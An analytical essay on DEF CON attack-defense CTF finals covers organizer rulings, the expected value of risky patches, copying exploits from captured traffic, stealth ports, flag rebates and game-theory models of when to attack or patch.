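Order of the Overflow's manual reviews led to a mistake in 2020. The service sloootmachine was about white-box cryptography, which tries to keep a key secret even from someone who can read the program that uses it. Teams patched it by supplying their own encryption module. The organizers forbade obfuscated modules because they wanted to test the cryptography, and reviewed modules as teams submitted them.

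Another team reported that Tea Deliverers had obfuscated its patch. According to Order of the Overflow, the organizers looked at the patch superficially, agreed, and cut Tea Deliverers off from the game. They then contacted the team's captain, who agreed to remove the patch, and they let the team back in after about six minutes, or roughly one tick.

Tea Deliverers had packed the patch with UPX, a common program compressor whose effect anyone can easily undo, rather than obfuscating it. Later in the game the team asked whether UPX was allowed, and the organizers decided that it was. The organizers realized only after the game that they had punished the team for using UPX, and they apologized for not asking the team first.

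The disconnection probably did not change the standings. The game lasted 32 hours, or about 320 ticks of six minutes, and Tea Deliverers finished fourth with 750 points, so it averaged a little over two points per tick. It was 91 points behind third place and 115 ahead of fifth. But the same mistake against A\*0\*E or PPP, who were only two points apart, could have decided the contest. Tea Deliverers also had to take down a legitimate patch, which may have hurt it more than the six minutes of disconnection. Since the organizers controlled all the service machines, they could have removed the patch themselves and left the team connected while they discussed it.

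The other incident involved bdooos, the service for which the organizers published a team's flag after a failed check instead of taking points. This penalty gave teams a reason to crash each other's copies. The organizers later argued that this was pointless because every other team would get the flag too. An attacker would indeed gain nothing on the other fourteen teams, but the victim could not redeem its own flag and would lose ground to all fifteen. A team in a close race for first place would therefore have gained by crashing the other leader's copy.

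Deliberate crashes were against the rules, but accidental ones while testing an exploit were acceptable. The organizers had not made this clear to everyone. To avoid giving one team a hint, they did not explain how bdooos worked and usually answered questions by saying that it was running as intended. This answer misled PPP. Afterward, the organizers considered making all questions and answers public by default, so that they could explain a penalty without favoring the team that asked.

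### When a risky patch is worth deploying

Suppose a patch has a probability *p* of breaking the service. If it does, the team needs *d* ticks to undo the damage and fails one check in each. If it works, it prevents *n* ticks of theft. Under the 2013 rules, a failed check and a theft each cost 19 points, so the expected gain is

19 × [(1 − *p*) × *n* − *p* × *d*].

The patch is worth deploying if this is positive, which means *n* must be larger than *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

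If a patch has a 30 percent chance of breaking the service, would take five ticks to undo and would prevent ten ticks of theft if it worked, the team should deploy it. The expected saving is 0.7 × 10 × 19 = 133 points, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 × 19 = 28.5 points. The table gives the number of ticks of theft at which a patch breaks even.

| Chance that the patch breaks the service | One tick to undo | Five ticks to undo |
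|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 |

A team that has kept the last working version of its program may be able to restore it within a tick, whereas writing another patch will take longer. The Overseers Collective estimates that major changes to patches in past finals came at most every 20 to 30 minutes, or four to six five-minute ticks. Keeping a working copy therefore makes even a patch that will probably fail worth trying if it could stop more than four ticks of theft.

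The formula is too cautious if the team is already losing its flag every tick and a broken patch would take the service down completely. Rivals can't steal a flag from a service that is down, so the team would lose 19 points for the failed check instead of 19 for the theft. It therefore loses nothing by trying the patch, however likely the patch is to fail. The formula does apply if a broken patch would leave the flaw open, because the team would lose points for both the failed check and the theft. It also applies if nobody has attacked yet, though *n* is then a guess. If there is a one-in-four chance that a rival will find the flaw and exploit it for 20 ticks, *n* is five.

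Even a team under attack should usually test first. In the example above, deploying at once has an expected value of 5.5 ticks. Suppose one tick of testing reduces the chance of breakage from 30 to 5 percent. The patch can then prevent only nine ticks of theft, but its expected value rises to 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 5 = 8.3 ticks. The extra 2.8 ticks are worth about 53 points.

The same arithmetic helps explain why teams copy public patches despite knowing they may contain backdoors. A copied patch is less likely to break the service, because the team can first watch it pass checks on its author's service. Suppose a copied patch has a 5 percent chance of breaking the service and a further 20 percent chance of containing a backdoor that its author uses every tick, in which case it prevents no loss. Copying is still worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 7.25 ticks, compared with 5.5 for the team's own untested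 patch. The calculation leaves out that a backdoor gives all the stolen points to one rival, which makes copying from a close competitor riskier.

If installing a patch always causes one failed check, as it did in 2016, the patch has to prevent more theft to be worthwhile. With the 2013 penalties, a 30 percent chance that the patch breaks the service, and five ticks to undo the breakage, the break-even point rises from 2.1 ticks of theft to 3.6.

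Under the 2018 rules, the organizers tested patches first and did not penalize failures, so a team had nothing to lose by submitting any patch that might work. Samurai submitted Hume's seven-byte patch with only a couple of ticks left. If a failed check had been penalized as heavily as a flag theft, and there had been no time to undo a mistake, the team would have needed a better than even chance of success to justify submitting it.

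## Sharing network traffic and copying exploits

A team has to know about a flaw before it can patch it. Hume found the one in reeducation by reading the program, which can take many hours with a larger service. If a rival finds the flaw first and attacks, the team can find it faster by studying the traffic to its own copy of the service, which contains a working exploit. The organizers decide whether the team may see that traffic. Over the years they have streamed it to the victims, delayed it, held it back until a service's run was nearly over, and let attackers give up points to hide it.

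### From a recording to an exploit

A packet capture contains small pieces of many connections mixed together, so the team's software first reassembles each connection to show everything the client and the service sent. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) reports that the processed recordings of the 2013 final contained around 10 million data streams, or about half a million for each of the twenty teams.

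The quickest way to narrow these down is to look for outgoing flags. Flags have a fixed format, so a program can search every response for a matching string. In 2025, Friendly Maltese Citizens used Tulip, an open-source tool for attack-defense contests, which added the label FLAG_OUT to any connection in which a rival had stolen a flag. Tulip handles TCP, the protocol that all of that year's traffic used. For other protocols, the team would have used Arkime, a more advanced tool, according to SRLabs.

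The defenders then have to isolate the input that did the damage. A marked connection also contains ordinary steps, such as choosing from a menu, and comparing it with a harmless connection helps to distinguish those steps from the attack. Some attacks extend over several connections. On the 2018 service bew, a visitor could alter the running server and come back later, so a connection that carried a flag out might contain only the last step of the attack.

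Next, the team can send the isolated input to an unpatched copy of the service on its own computers. If the attack works there, the team can add it to the script that already runs its other exploits against every rival each tick, without knowing what the flaw is. To write a patch, however, somebody has to follow the input through the program and find where the program mishandles it. This is still much faster than searching the whole program, because the input leads to the flaw.

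Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) described the defender's side in a worked example for players. A team called Milliways notices an attack that is "super noisy" because it runs ten times a round, confirms that its program is vulnerable, and uploads a repaired version. Confirming the vulnerability is worth the time because rivals also send attacks that don't work, and a needless patch in 2016 caused a round of failed service checks.

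### When replaying is not enough

In the first stage of Jukebooox, Friendly Maltese Citizens only had to replay a captured song to copy an exploit, because the song file contained the attack. The team's player believes that many other teams did the same.

The second stage, a simulated laptop that recorded the jukebox's music, took more work. The team soon saw in the program's code that the laptop could keep using memory after freeing it, but they couldn't trigger the bug until they tried a song captured from another team.

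After the contest the team learned why. The laptop had a simulated hard disk, and certain sounds shook it enough to make writes fail, as researchers had shown with real disks. The flaw appeared after at least 16 failed writes. The captured song caused these failures, and the team wrote the rest of the exploit itself. The player wonders whether any team fully understood the acoustics, or whether some had tried files until one worked.

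So the team understood how to exploit the memory error but used the other team's trigger without understanding it. An organizer would have trouble classifying this as copying or original work. It was harder than replaying stage one, and most of the exploit was new, but the team might not have scored without the recording.

The full attack was harder to copy, probably because it depended on where the victim's computer had placed certain code in memory. Modern systems change these locations each time a program starts. The exploit therefore had to read an address from the running service and adapt to it, but a recording contains only the address from one earlier run.

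A copied attack can also fail to bring back a flag because of its shellcode, the short piece of the attacker's own code that a program usually runs once the attacker controls it. The shellcode might send the flag to the original attacker's computer, so a team that replayed the attack unchanged would send its stolen flags there too.

In *Your Exploit is Mine*, Bao, Wang and colleagues present ShellSwap, a system that replaces an exploit's shellcode automatically. ShellSwap runs the captured exploit in isolation, records the path it takes through the program, and finds the moment when the attacker gains control. It then tries to insert the new code without changing anything that happens before that moment. The new code may be too long for the available memory, or the program may overwrite part of it before it runs. The new code can also change how the program handles the input, so that the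 attack never reaches the flaw.

The researchers tested ShellSwap on 20 exploits for 11 programs from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, trying five pieces of replacement code with each. ShellSwap produced a working exploit in 88 of the 100 cases, compared with 31 for an earlier method that they rebuilt for the test. The shortest replacement code worked in 95 percent of cases, and the two longest in 85 and 75 percent.

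The average times are more useful to someone planning a contest:

| How ShellSwap adapted the exploit | Working exploits | Average time | Five-minute ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged the new code in memory | 57 | 20 seconds | Less than one |
| Also changed the path through the program | 31 | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 31 |
| Failed | 12 | – | – |

More than half of the adapted exploits would have been ready within the same tick, while the slower ones would have missed much of a seven-hour day. ShellSwap's fallback did better on this test, working with 19 of the 20 exploits. It inserted a very short program to receive the rest of the code from the attacker, which requires the connection to the victim to stay open.

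These programs were simpler than most services in a DEF CON final. They ran on a special platform with only seven system calls, and the researchers had to add shellcode by hand to exploits that lacked it. Bao and colleagues also excluded attacks that must first read an address from the victim, so ShellSwap could not have adapted the exploit for the second stage of Jukebooox, for example.

### Disguising an attack

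Attackers know that their victims inspect network traffic, so many teams have tools that make their own traffic harder to copy. Some tools hide the theft, for example by encoding the flag before sending it. A search for the usual flag format then finds nothing, and the victim may not notice the connection among half a million others. Other tools leave the theft visible but make the exploit's input hard to follow or look different every time.

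An exploit may also be hard to copy even if its author did nothing to protect it. Some services start each session by sending the client a new random value, which the client must use in its reply. A recorded reply contains the old value, so the service rejects it. Encryption can also defeat a tool that only replays recorded bytes, but a person who understands the service can often work around either obstacle.

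Disguising an exploit also takes the attacking team time, and the added complexity gives the exploit more ways to fail. Friendly Maltese Citizens had no special tools for this in 2025. A contest with open traffic therefore favors teams that have spent several years building software to copy attacks and protect their own.

### How much copying there was in 2013

Nunes and colleagues used the 2013 recordings to study attribution, or working out who is behind a cyberattack. Such research usually lacks a reliable answer to check against, but the contest recordings identify the team that sent each stream. The researchers called an attack deceptive if several teams had sent identical content to the same victim. Just under 35 percent of the distinct attacks were deceptive. Repeats of an attack by teams other than the first to use it made up almost 90 percent of the total.

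Those two figures are compatible because teams rerun a successful exploit constantly. If one team writes an exploit, ten others copy it, and all eleven use a script to send it every few minutes, then ten of every eleven attacks are copies. But calling these copies "deceptive" is misleading, because a team that replays an exploit to get points isn't necessarily trying to look like somebody else.

The 90 percent is also a share of recorded traffic, not of stolen flags. Nunes and colleagues do not describe removing failed attacks or harmless connections, so two teams that connected to a service and sent the same menu choice would presumably count as using the same attack.

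A rough calculation suggests that most of the ten million streams stole no new flags. In each of the 263 rounds, each of the twenty teams could lose a service's flag to at most nineteen rivals, which allows 263 × 20 × 19 = 99,940 thefts per service over the whole contest. For every stream to have stolen a new flag, the teams would have needed about a hundred services, far more than they had.

The researchers matched streams by a checksum, which changes completely if a single byte changes. They would therefore also have missed the more skillful copying, in which a team altered the exploit it had copied. The figures are good evidence that identical traffic from different teams was common, but they don't measure how many flags teams stole with copied exploits.

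They also trained several programs to identify the attackers, using the first 90 percent of the traffic against each team for training and the last 10 percent for testing. The best program identified the right attacker 37 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a random guess among nineteen rivals. Most of its mistakes involved attacks that several teams had used, which gives some further evidence about copying.

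Discarding the copies and training only on the team that first used each attack lowered accuracy to 34 percent. Keeping the three teams that had used each attack most often raised it to 42 percent. The copying teams' habits were apparently regular enough to help identify them.

A researcher could now measure copying more directly. Order of the Overflow published the traffic, the scoring database and a list of open and hidden attacks from the 2020 final. The researcher could match each redeemed flag to the connection that carried it out, to exclude failed attacks, and compare similar inputs as well as identical ones, to catch altered copies. The hidden attacks would help distinguish copying from independent discovery, since a victim could not have copied them from its own recordings.

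### What organizers have let victims see

The table compares the rules for the years in which they are reasonably clear.

| Years | Traffic available to the victim | When the victim could see an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Recordings of five minutes each | 10 to 15 minutes later |
| 2016 | A stream of service checks and attacks | During the game, from the contest firewall |
| 2018–2019 | Recordings for each service | After the service turned orange |
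| 2020–2021 | Everything except attacks through the stealth port | At once in 2020, or never if hidden |
| 2025 | Incoming traffic | Soon enough to copy exploits during the game |
| 2026 | Recorded traffic, with points for recovering stolen flags | Unclear |

In 2013, Legitimate Business Syndicate gave each team five-minute recordings of network traffic through a server, after a ten-minute delay. The file was always called "latest", so a team probably needed a script to download each recording before the next replaced it. An attacker who ran an exploit every five minutes would have taken about three flags by the time the victim could see the first attack, and the victim would still have to write a patch.

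The delay may have protected attackers less than it appears to. Teams could replace the programs on their machines that year, which would have let a team make its own program record everything it received. A delay is much easier to enforce when the organizers run the machines.

In 2013, a team earned fewer points when a rival copied its exploit, because the teams that stole a flag split its 19 points. Suppose one team had the only exploit for a service and it worked on all nineteen rivals. The team would gain 19 × 19 = 361 points per round. If one victim copied the exploit and patched its own service, the two teams would split the points from the remaining eighteen victims, each getting 9 points per victim after rounding down. The original attacker's gain would fall to 18 × 9 = 162 points per round.

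LegitBS called the resulting choice a "terrible calculus" for the leading teams. The victims with the most points left to steal were also the most likely to copy an exploit and use it on others, while the teams too weak to copy it soon had few points left. An attacker could avoid the strong teams, but would then give up most of the points the exploit could win.

For 2016, LegitBS adopted the programmable firewall from the Cyber Grand Challenge. It sent each team the traffic from service checks and attacks together over UDP, which does not resend lost data, so teams had to be ready to record the stream as it arrived. Teams could also use captured attacks to write and upload rules telling the firewall what to block. A rule that blocks one particular input is quick to write, but a rival can often get past it by changing the input slightly.

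Searching outgoing traffic for flags was also less useful that year, because in one type of attack no secret had to leave the program. The attacking team instead proved that it could control certain values inside the victim's processor. Defenders had to recognize such an attack by its effect on the program, or notice the same odd input arriving ten times a round.

In 2018, by contrast, Order of the Overflow withheld each service's traffic until the service turned orange, late in its life. It told players that it wanted them to spend less time "ripping exploits off the wire" and more time hacking. Without the traffic, a team under attack had to find the flaw by studying the program, even if the attack was simple and every other team was already using it.

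Order of the Overflow (2019) notes that players received most of the game's event data, with a delay, during the first two days of that year's final. The published data include every recorded exploitation event, so a team could probably learn that a rival was stealing flags from one of its services and work on that service first, though it could not see how the rival did it.

After two years, the organizers thought the change had gone too far. They had wanted to discourage automated replay, but the delay had also made it much less important for a team to understand what was happening on its own network, which they considered a real skill. In 2020 they let each attacker decide whether to hide its traffic.

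### Stealth ports

In 2020, each service had a normal port and a stealth port, both connected to the same program. The victim immediately received a recording of any traffic through the normal port, but never of traffic through the stealth port. A flag stolen through the stealth port was worth half a point instead of a full one.

The reduction applied if the attacker sent any traffic through that victim's stealth port during the tick. Otherwise, a team could have sent the revealing part of an attack through the stealth port and collected the flag through the normal port for full value. Attackers chose separately for each victim and each tick, so a team could hide from some rivals while attacking others openly.

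In the first half of the game, almost all the attacks that Order of the Overflow saw came through the stealth ports. Later, a team's decision to hide an attack seemed to depend on whether the victim was ahead of it in the standings, whether the service would soon close, and whether the victim was good enough at network analysis to find the attack. These reasons are the organizers' guesses, though the last one fits what LegitBS had seen in 2013. Whether hiding an attack was worth losing half the points depended on timing.

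The organizers also noticed that perfect secrecy prolonged the life of flaws that are hard to find but easy to exploit. Normally, the first attacks reveal such a flaw, the victims patch it, and a few of them use it on others. With perfect secrecy, every team had to find the flaw through difficult analysis of the program. Until a team found it, that team kept losing flags to an attack it might have understood within minutes from recorded traffic.

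Order of the Overflow had seen one team pull far ahead in this way in earlier years. In 2020 it limited such leads by capping stolen flags at 600 per service, though the cap didn't help victims find the flaw. A team that stole flags from all fifteen rivals every tick would reach the cap after 40 ticks, or about four hours. If it hid every attack, it would finish with 300 points instead of 600.

The organizers suggested that a future game should allow some stealth while preventing attacks of this kind, but they didn't propose a method. One possibility would be to release hidden traffic after a fixed time, such as an hour. The attacker would still benefit from finding the flaw first, and the other teams could then learn from the traffic.

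In 2021, Order of the Overflow kept the same two ways of connecting to a service, with the same trade-off. It also anonymized the traffic recordings that teams received during the game, then published them without the anonymization afterward. The filter presumably hid who had made each connection, which would make it harder for a team to retaliate or to write a patch that accepted only the organizers' service checks.

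Stealth ports, like long delays, work only if the organizers control the machines, because a team that could make its service record its input would see everything sent to the stealth port. Organizers who let teams run their own machines would have to rely on disguised traffic, which favors the teams with the best tools.

Most of the record for the Nautilus Institute's years comes from 2025. Friendly Maltese Citizens could inspect incoming traffic in time to replay an attack on one stage of Jukebooox and study an attack on the next. The player mentions no stealth port, and the team's rivals evidently thought it worth disguising their own traffic. Every patch was also public, so a team could learn about a flaw from its rivals' patches as well as their attacks.

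### Paying victims to look

The Benevolent Bureau of Birds added a reward for network analysis in 2026. According to Georgia Tech, a team that recovered a stolen flag from recorded traffic got back part of the points it had lost to the theft. Players called this the rebate mechanic. Georgia Tech does not give the size of the rebate or the time limit for claiming it, and it is unclear whether the thief lost points when the victim recovered the flag.

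In 2013, too, teams could recover part of a loss by redeeming their own flags. If only one team had stolen the flag, the victim became the second team to share the 19 points and got 9 of them back. The 2026 rebate was meant to reward teams for finding the theft, but the 2013 rules rewarded them for noticing a gap in the rules, because a victim could log in to its own machine and read the flag.

The rebate also gave a team a reason to study its traffic when it had no use for the exploit, perhaps because it already knew the flaw or couldn't write a patch before the end of the day. Under earlier rules, such a team would have gained nothing more by examining further thefts, but the rebate gave it something for each flag it recovered.

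The rebate rewarded defenders for inspecting traffic, whereas the stealth port had penalized attackers for hiding it. The rebate probably made disguises more valuable, because an attacker who encoded the flag well enough could keep the victim from both copying the exploit and claiming the rebate. One of the 2026 challenges involved carrying data out in patterns from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A search for the flag's usual format would probably have missed a flag hidden this way.

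Much of the work could still be automated. Kevin Stevens, a Georgia Tech student on the winning team, Blue Water, created and maintained a program to manage the rebates. If the flags leave in their normal format, such a program can find and submit them every tick without anyone understanding the attack. This resembles the tool-driven replay that Order of the Overflow had tried to discourage, but it harms the original attacker less because recovering a flag doesn't give anyone else the exploit.

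An organizer who copies the idea needs a way to tell where a recovered flag came from, because a team with its own exploit could attack its own service, read the current flag and submit it as if it had found it in a recording. One solution is to give each attacker a separate copy of the service, as in 2020, and to put a different flag in each copy. The victim then can't read the stolen flag from the copy it can reach itself. The submitted flag also identifies the attacker whose copy it came from, so the organizers can check whether that team stole it.

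The size of the rebate also matters. Suppose a team loses ten points when its flag is stolen. If the rebate returns nine, a team with a good recovery program loses only one point per theft and has little reason to risk a patch that might break the service. If it returns one, few teams will bother to decode a disguised flag. The right amount also depends on how many teams steal from the same service, because finding eleven differently disguised copies of a flag takes the victim much more work than finding one.

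## Timing the attack and the patch

A team that finds a flaw before anyone else has to decide how soon to use it. Attacks and public patches both reveal something about the flaw, but if the team waits, another team may find it.

| Choice | What the team gets | What rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Flags until the victims patch | The exploit, from their traffic |
| Hold the exploit | Nothing yet | Nothing |
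| Patch | Protection if somebody else finds the flaw | Where the flaw is, if patches are public |
| Patch and attack | Flags and protection | The exploit, and where the flaw is if patches are public |

A team can safely leave its own copy of a service unpatched while no other team knows about the flaw. Once the team attacks, a victim can copy the exploit and use it against the attacker.

### The organizers' example from 2016

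LegitBS's 2016 story for players, in which a team called Milliways notices a noisy attack, also gives the round of each step. An exploit started running in the round after its upload. A patch took one round longer because it caused downtime.

| Round | The attacker, ShadyTel | The defender, Milliways |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Uploads an exploit | Has seen nothing |
| 17–19 | Gains points when the exploit works | Loses points and studies the traffic |
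| 20 | Can still score | Uploads a patch |
| 21 | Cannot score, but can download the patch | Fails every service check |
| 22 | Needs a new exploit if the patch is good | Passes the checks again |

Milliways was exposed to theft for four rounds and then down for a fifth round during the repair. If it had uploaded the patch in round 17, as soon as it saw the attack, it would have been exposed for one round and down for one, so the analysis added three rounds of exposure.

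If ShadyTel found a hole in the patch during round 21, it could upload a new exploit immediately and run it in round 22, the first round in which the patched service worked.

ShadyTel chose ten runs a round because its exploit was unreliable. An exploit that works half the time succeeds at least once in 94 percent of rounds if it runs four times a round, and in 99.9 percent if it runs ten times. At that rate, the last six runs would add little and would give the victim more traffic to find.

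### A finder and a copier

The 2016 example has one victim, but in a real final the attacker has many, and a victim that learns the exploit can use it on all the others. The following invented game has ten teams and one service that runs for 60 ticks. Each stolen flag is worth one point.

Team A finds the flaw, patches its own copy, keeps the patch private, and attacks all nine rivals in each of the 51 ticks from 10 to 60. Team B copies the exploit and starts replaying it one tick after seeing the traffic. B's own patch takes effect one tick after that. The other eight teams never patch or copy.

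If B sees its traffic immediately, it replays the exploit from tick 11 and is safe from tick 12:

- A takes 8 × 51 = 408 flags from the eight passive teams and 2 from B, for a total of 410.
- B takes 8 × 50 = 400 flags from the same eight teams.

If the organizers withhold the traffic until tick 50, B starts at tick 51 and is safe from tick 52:

- A takes the same 408 flags, and 42 from B, for a total of 450.
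- B takes 8 × 10 = 80 flags.

If A instead sends every attack through a stealth port, as teams could in 2020 and 2021, B never sees the exploit. A takes 9 × 51 = 459 flags at half a point each, for a total of 229.5 points, and B gets nothing.

Under Order of the Overflow's rules, A could also hide its attacks only from B and attack the other eight teams openly. It would score 408 + 51 × 0.5 = 433.5 points, and B would again get nothing.

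| Case | A | B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate traffic | 410 | 400 | 10 |
| Traffic withheld until tick 50 | 450 | 80 | 370 |
| Stealth against everyone | 229.5 | 0 | 229.5 |
| Stealth against B only | 433.5 | 0 | 433.5 |

A scores 180.5 fewer points by hiding from everyone than by attacking openly, but its lead over B grows from 10 to 229.5. This is worthwhile if B is A's only serious rival for first place, but not if A is chasing a third team that scores its points on other services. Hiding from B alone is better than either approach, but A has to know which rival is the copier.

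### Which assumptions matter most

A's lead depends mainly on how fast B is. If B's first replay comes *r* ticks after A's first attack, A takes 408 + *r* + 1 flags and B takes 8 × (51 − *r*). A therefore leads by 9*r* + 1 points. Each tick of delay adds nine points to that lead because B misses eight flags and A steals one more from B. The harder exploits in the ShellSwap experiment took about 31 ticks to adapt on average. At that speed, B would trail A by 280 points even with immediate access to traffic.

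A's total depends more on the eight passive teams. Suppose *k* of the nine rivals patch as quickly as B. If A attacks openly, it takes 459 − 49*k* flags. When all nine patch that quickly, A gets only 18 flags, compared with 229.5 points from hiding every attack. With four fast rivals, A still scores more by attacking everyone openly (263), but with five it scores more by hiding from everyone (229.5 against 214).

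A can also make this choice separately for each victim. An open attack earns a point per tick until the victim's patch takes effect, and a hidden one earns half a point per tick until the service closes. Hiding earns more if the service has more than twice as long to run as the victim would need to patch. Against B, which is exposed for two ticks, A should hide if more than four ticks remain. Against a team that needs 20 ticks, it should hide only if more than 40 remain. These thresholds are based only on the flags A captures. If the victim is a close competitor that would use the exploit on others, A has reason to hide even when less time remains.

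The model counts only stolen flags. Under Order of the Overflow's 2021 rules, a team also earned a defense point in each tick when another team lost a flag from a service and it did not. A would earn 51 of these points in every case. B would earn 49 if it received traffic immediately, 9 if traffic was withheld until tick 50, and none if A hid its attacks from B, so secrecy would help A a little more than the table shows.

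Every team that steals a flag gets its full value, so A loses nothing when B steals from the same teams. If the teams that stole a flag split its value, as they did in 2013, A would score 210 points and B 200 with immediate traffic.

#### Holding the exploit

Waiting does not help A against a team that copies exploits as fast as B does. If A starts at tick 30 with immediate traffic, it takes 250 flags and B takes 240. The lead is still 10 points, and A has given up 160 points that could have helped it against other teams. If another team found the flaw while A was waiting, A would also have wasted the time when only it knew about the flaw.

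A team that finishes an exploit near the end of a day may do better to wait until morning to use it, because attacking before the network closes gives rivals all night to study the traffic. Suppose team A finishes its exploit with two ticks left in the day, the service will run for 40 more ticks the next day, and team B would need 20 ticks of playing time to copy the attack. If B can copy it overnight, attacking at once gives A only two ticks before B has the exploit, while waiting until morning gives A 20.

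If A attacks at once, it takes 18 flags that evening. B spends the night studying the recording and arrives with a working exploit and a patch. Each team takes 320 flags the next day, so A finishes with 338 and B with 320. If A waits until morning, it takes 341 flags and B takes 160. Waiting gives A three more flags and increases its lead from 18 to 181. Waiting is still a gamble, because other teams are looking for flaws that night too.

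#### Public patches

A public patch may reveal the flaw that the hidden traffic was protecting. Suppose A installs its patch at tick 10, and B can learn the flaw from it as fast as from an attack. A then scores 410 to B's 400, whether or not traffic is withheld. If A hides its attacks, it gives up half its points and B copies the exploit anyway, so A scores 205 to B's 400. A could avoid this by leaving its own service unpatched until another team was ready to attack it, though A might notice too late.

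A public patch may reveal less than this in practice. Team Shellphish (2017) explains in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that patched programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, the 2016 contest between autonomous computers, could contain code meant to crash or stall analysis tools. The team's system, Mechanical Phish, ran its heavier analysis only on the original programs, and the team knew of no rival that had risked running such analysis on patched ones. One of Shellphish's own tricks made a common emulator hang, which also broke the organizers' live display.

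Shellphish also put a backdoor in every patch in case a rival installed the patch. When the patched program received a secret four-byte input, it sent back a number and waited for the matching answer. Shellphish had computed the answers to all 524,288 possible numbers in advance. A rival would have needed about four billion guesses on average, within a ten-second limit.

In a final between people, an organizer should still assume that a public patch will teach somebody.

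### A game-theory model

In *How Shall We Play a Game?* (2017), Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used game theory to study the same decision. They also had in mind governments, which have to decide whether to disclose a newly found flaw or use it against an adversary. Tiffany Bao, also the first author of the ShellSwap paper, helped run the finals from 2018 as a member of Order of the Overflow.

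The model has two players and one flaw. In any round, a player who doesn't know the flaw can only wait, while one who does can attack, patch, or hold the exploit for later, which is called stockpiling. The state of the game consists of the round number, the round in which someone released a patch (if anyone has), and whether each player knows the flaw.

Releasing a patch also discloses the flaw. After that, a player with an exploit can only attack or do nothing. Five quantities describe each player:

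- *p*, the chance of finding the flaw independently in a given round
- *q*, the chance of recovering an exploit from an incoming attack and reusing it, which they call ricocheting
- *h*, the progress of the player's own patching after disclosure
- *δ*, the number of rounds needed to build an exploit from somebody else's patch
- *u*, the gain from attacking in a given round

Each player's gain is the other's loss. After disclosure, an attack should earn only the part of *u* that comes from machines the victim has not yet patched. The paper defines *h* as the share already patched but multiplies the attacker's gain by it, so the formulas make sense only if *h* is the share still vulnerable.

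Neither player can see whether the other knows the flaw, so each estimates the probability, *b*, that the other does. After a round without an attack, the estimate rises to 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the other player's chance of discovering the flaw independently. After a round in which the other player came under attack, it rises to 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *q* is the other player's chance of learning the flaw from the attack. If the other player also attacks, the estimate becomes 1.

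Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw in each round and a 50 percent chance of copying each attack. If a team initially puts the chance that the rival knows the flaw at zero, it should raise that estimate to 41 percent after holding the exploit for five rounds, or to 98 percent after attacking for five rounds instead. Holding an exploit therefore keeps the flaw much less secret than it seems to, even against a moderately good opponent.

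The researchers then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They worked backward from the last round. Once one player has released a patch, the other should attack as soon as it has an exploit and keep attacking. The player that released the patch already knows the flaw, so it learns nothing from these attacks.

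#### When patching comes first

Advice from earlier research was simpler. In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Moore and colleagues modeled players who could both attack and defend. Each player chose once between attacking and disclosing the flaw, and the best choice for the player who found it first was always to attack. Schramm later built a model that included time and found that an attacker should not wait, but the model assumed that each player knew when the other had found the flaw.

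Bao and colleagues found that in games with several rounds and hidden knowledge, a player should sometimes patch first and attack afterward. In one example, player 1 gained 1 point from an attack, while player 2 gained 20. Player 2 also had a 90 percent chance of copying any attack but was much slower to patch. Player 1's best plan was to disclose the flaw, use its head start in patching, and attack two rounds later while player 2 was still partly exposed.

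In another case, the best strategy for both players was to patch and never attack. Player 1 had too much to lose if it attacked and player 2 copied its exploit. If player 1 stockpiled the exploit instead, player 2 might find the flaw anyway. Player 1 could also finish patching before player 2 had built an exploit from the patch.

This peaceful result required both fast patching and a risk of copying. When the researchers set the chance of copying to zero, both players attacked as soon as they could. When they made player 2 patch more slowly, player 1 attacked. In the patch-first case, players also became more aggressive when the game had only one or two rounds, because a copied exploit then had little time to hurt the attacker. The thresholds in the finder-and-copier model likewise make open attacks more attractive as a service approaches its end.

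The two-player restriction is the most important limit on applying this to a DEF CON final. With two players, a copied exploit can only hurt the team that wrote it, but in the ten-team example, A was already safe and all 400 of B's flags came from other teams. Patching also works differently when patches are private, because a team can repair its own copy without disclosing anything.

The researchers list other limitations. They assumed that both players act rationally and know each other's abilities, and they did not allow a team to pretend to be weak. They counted finding a flaw as having an exploit for it. They also treated each flaw separately, without limits on staff or computers, whereas a team in the finals may have to choose between writing an exploit for one service and a patch for another.

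### Testing the timing on a real contest

Bao and colleagues tested their model on the scores from the Cyber Grand Challenge. They chose Mechanical Phish, which came third of seven, because it attacked as soon as it had an exploit. They could therefore tell roughly when it had found each flaw. They treated the other six systems as one opponent and each program as a separate game. The contest was not zero-sum, so they calculated an equilibrium only for the current round.

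They first estimated the players' abilities from the first 80 rounds and rescored the rest. Their strategy improved the result on 5 of 11 programs and raised the total for those rounds from 38,599 to 40,733. In a second test, they estimated abilities from only the first 15 rounds and rescored the whole contest. Mechanical Phish's score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place.

The original strategy was a weak baseline, however. Team Shellphish had seen only one reason to hold back an attack: a victim might steal the exploit. The team could not tell which rivals already had an exploit, so its system attacked at once and as often as possible. The team would have preferred to patch a program only after somebody exploited it, but found exploitation too hard to detect, so it decided to patch every program once. If an exploit was ready in a program's second round, the system let it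 run for a round before patching.

This plan assumed that rivals would exploit about 70 percent of the programs, the share that competitors had crashed in the qualifying event. But even the worst-hit system lost flags on only 18 of 82 programs.

Without an attack bonus, a program earned about 200 points in a round if nobody exploited it and 100 if somebody did. It earned nothing in the round after a patch. A patch installed before any attack therefore produced a net gain only if it prevented exploits in more than two rounds.

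Fuzyll (2016) rescored the contest in *the only winning move* and found that a system that did nothing would have come third, with 258,500 points. The figures imply that exploits succeeded during an average of only about three rounds per program. Even a perfect patch would have saved only slightly more points than it lost on an average program. Shellphish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches because they broke or slowed the program.

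The table compares Shellphish's own rescoring with the result from the game-theory model.

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every program, as it did | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Follow the game-theory model | 268,543 | 2nd |
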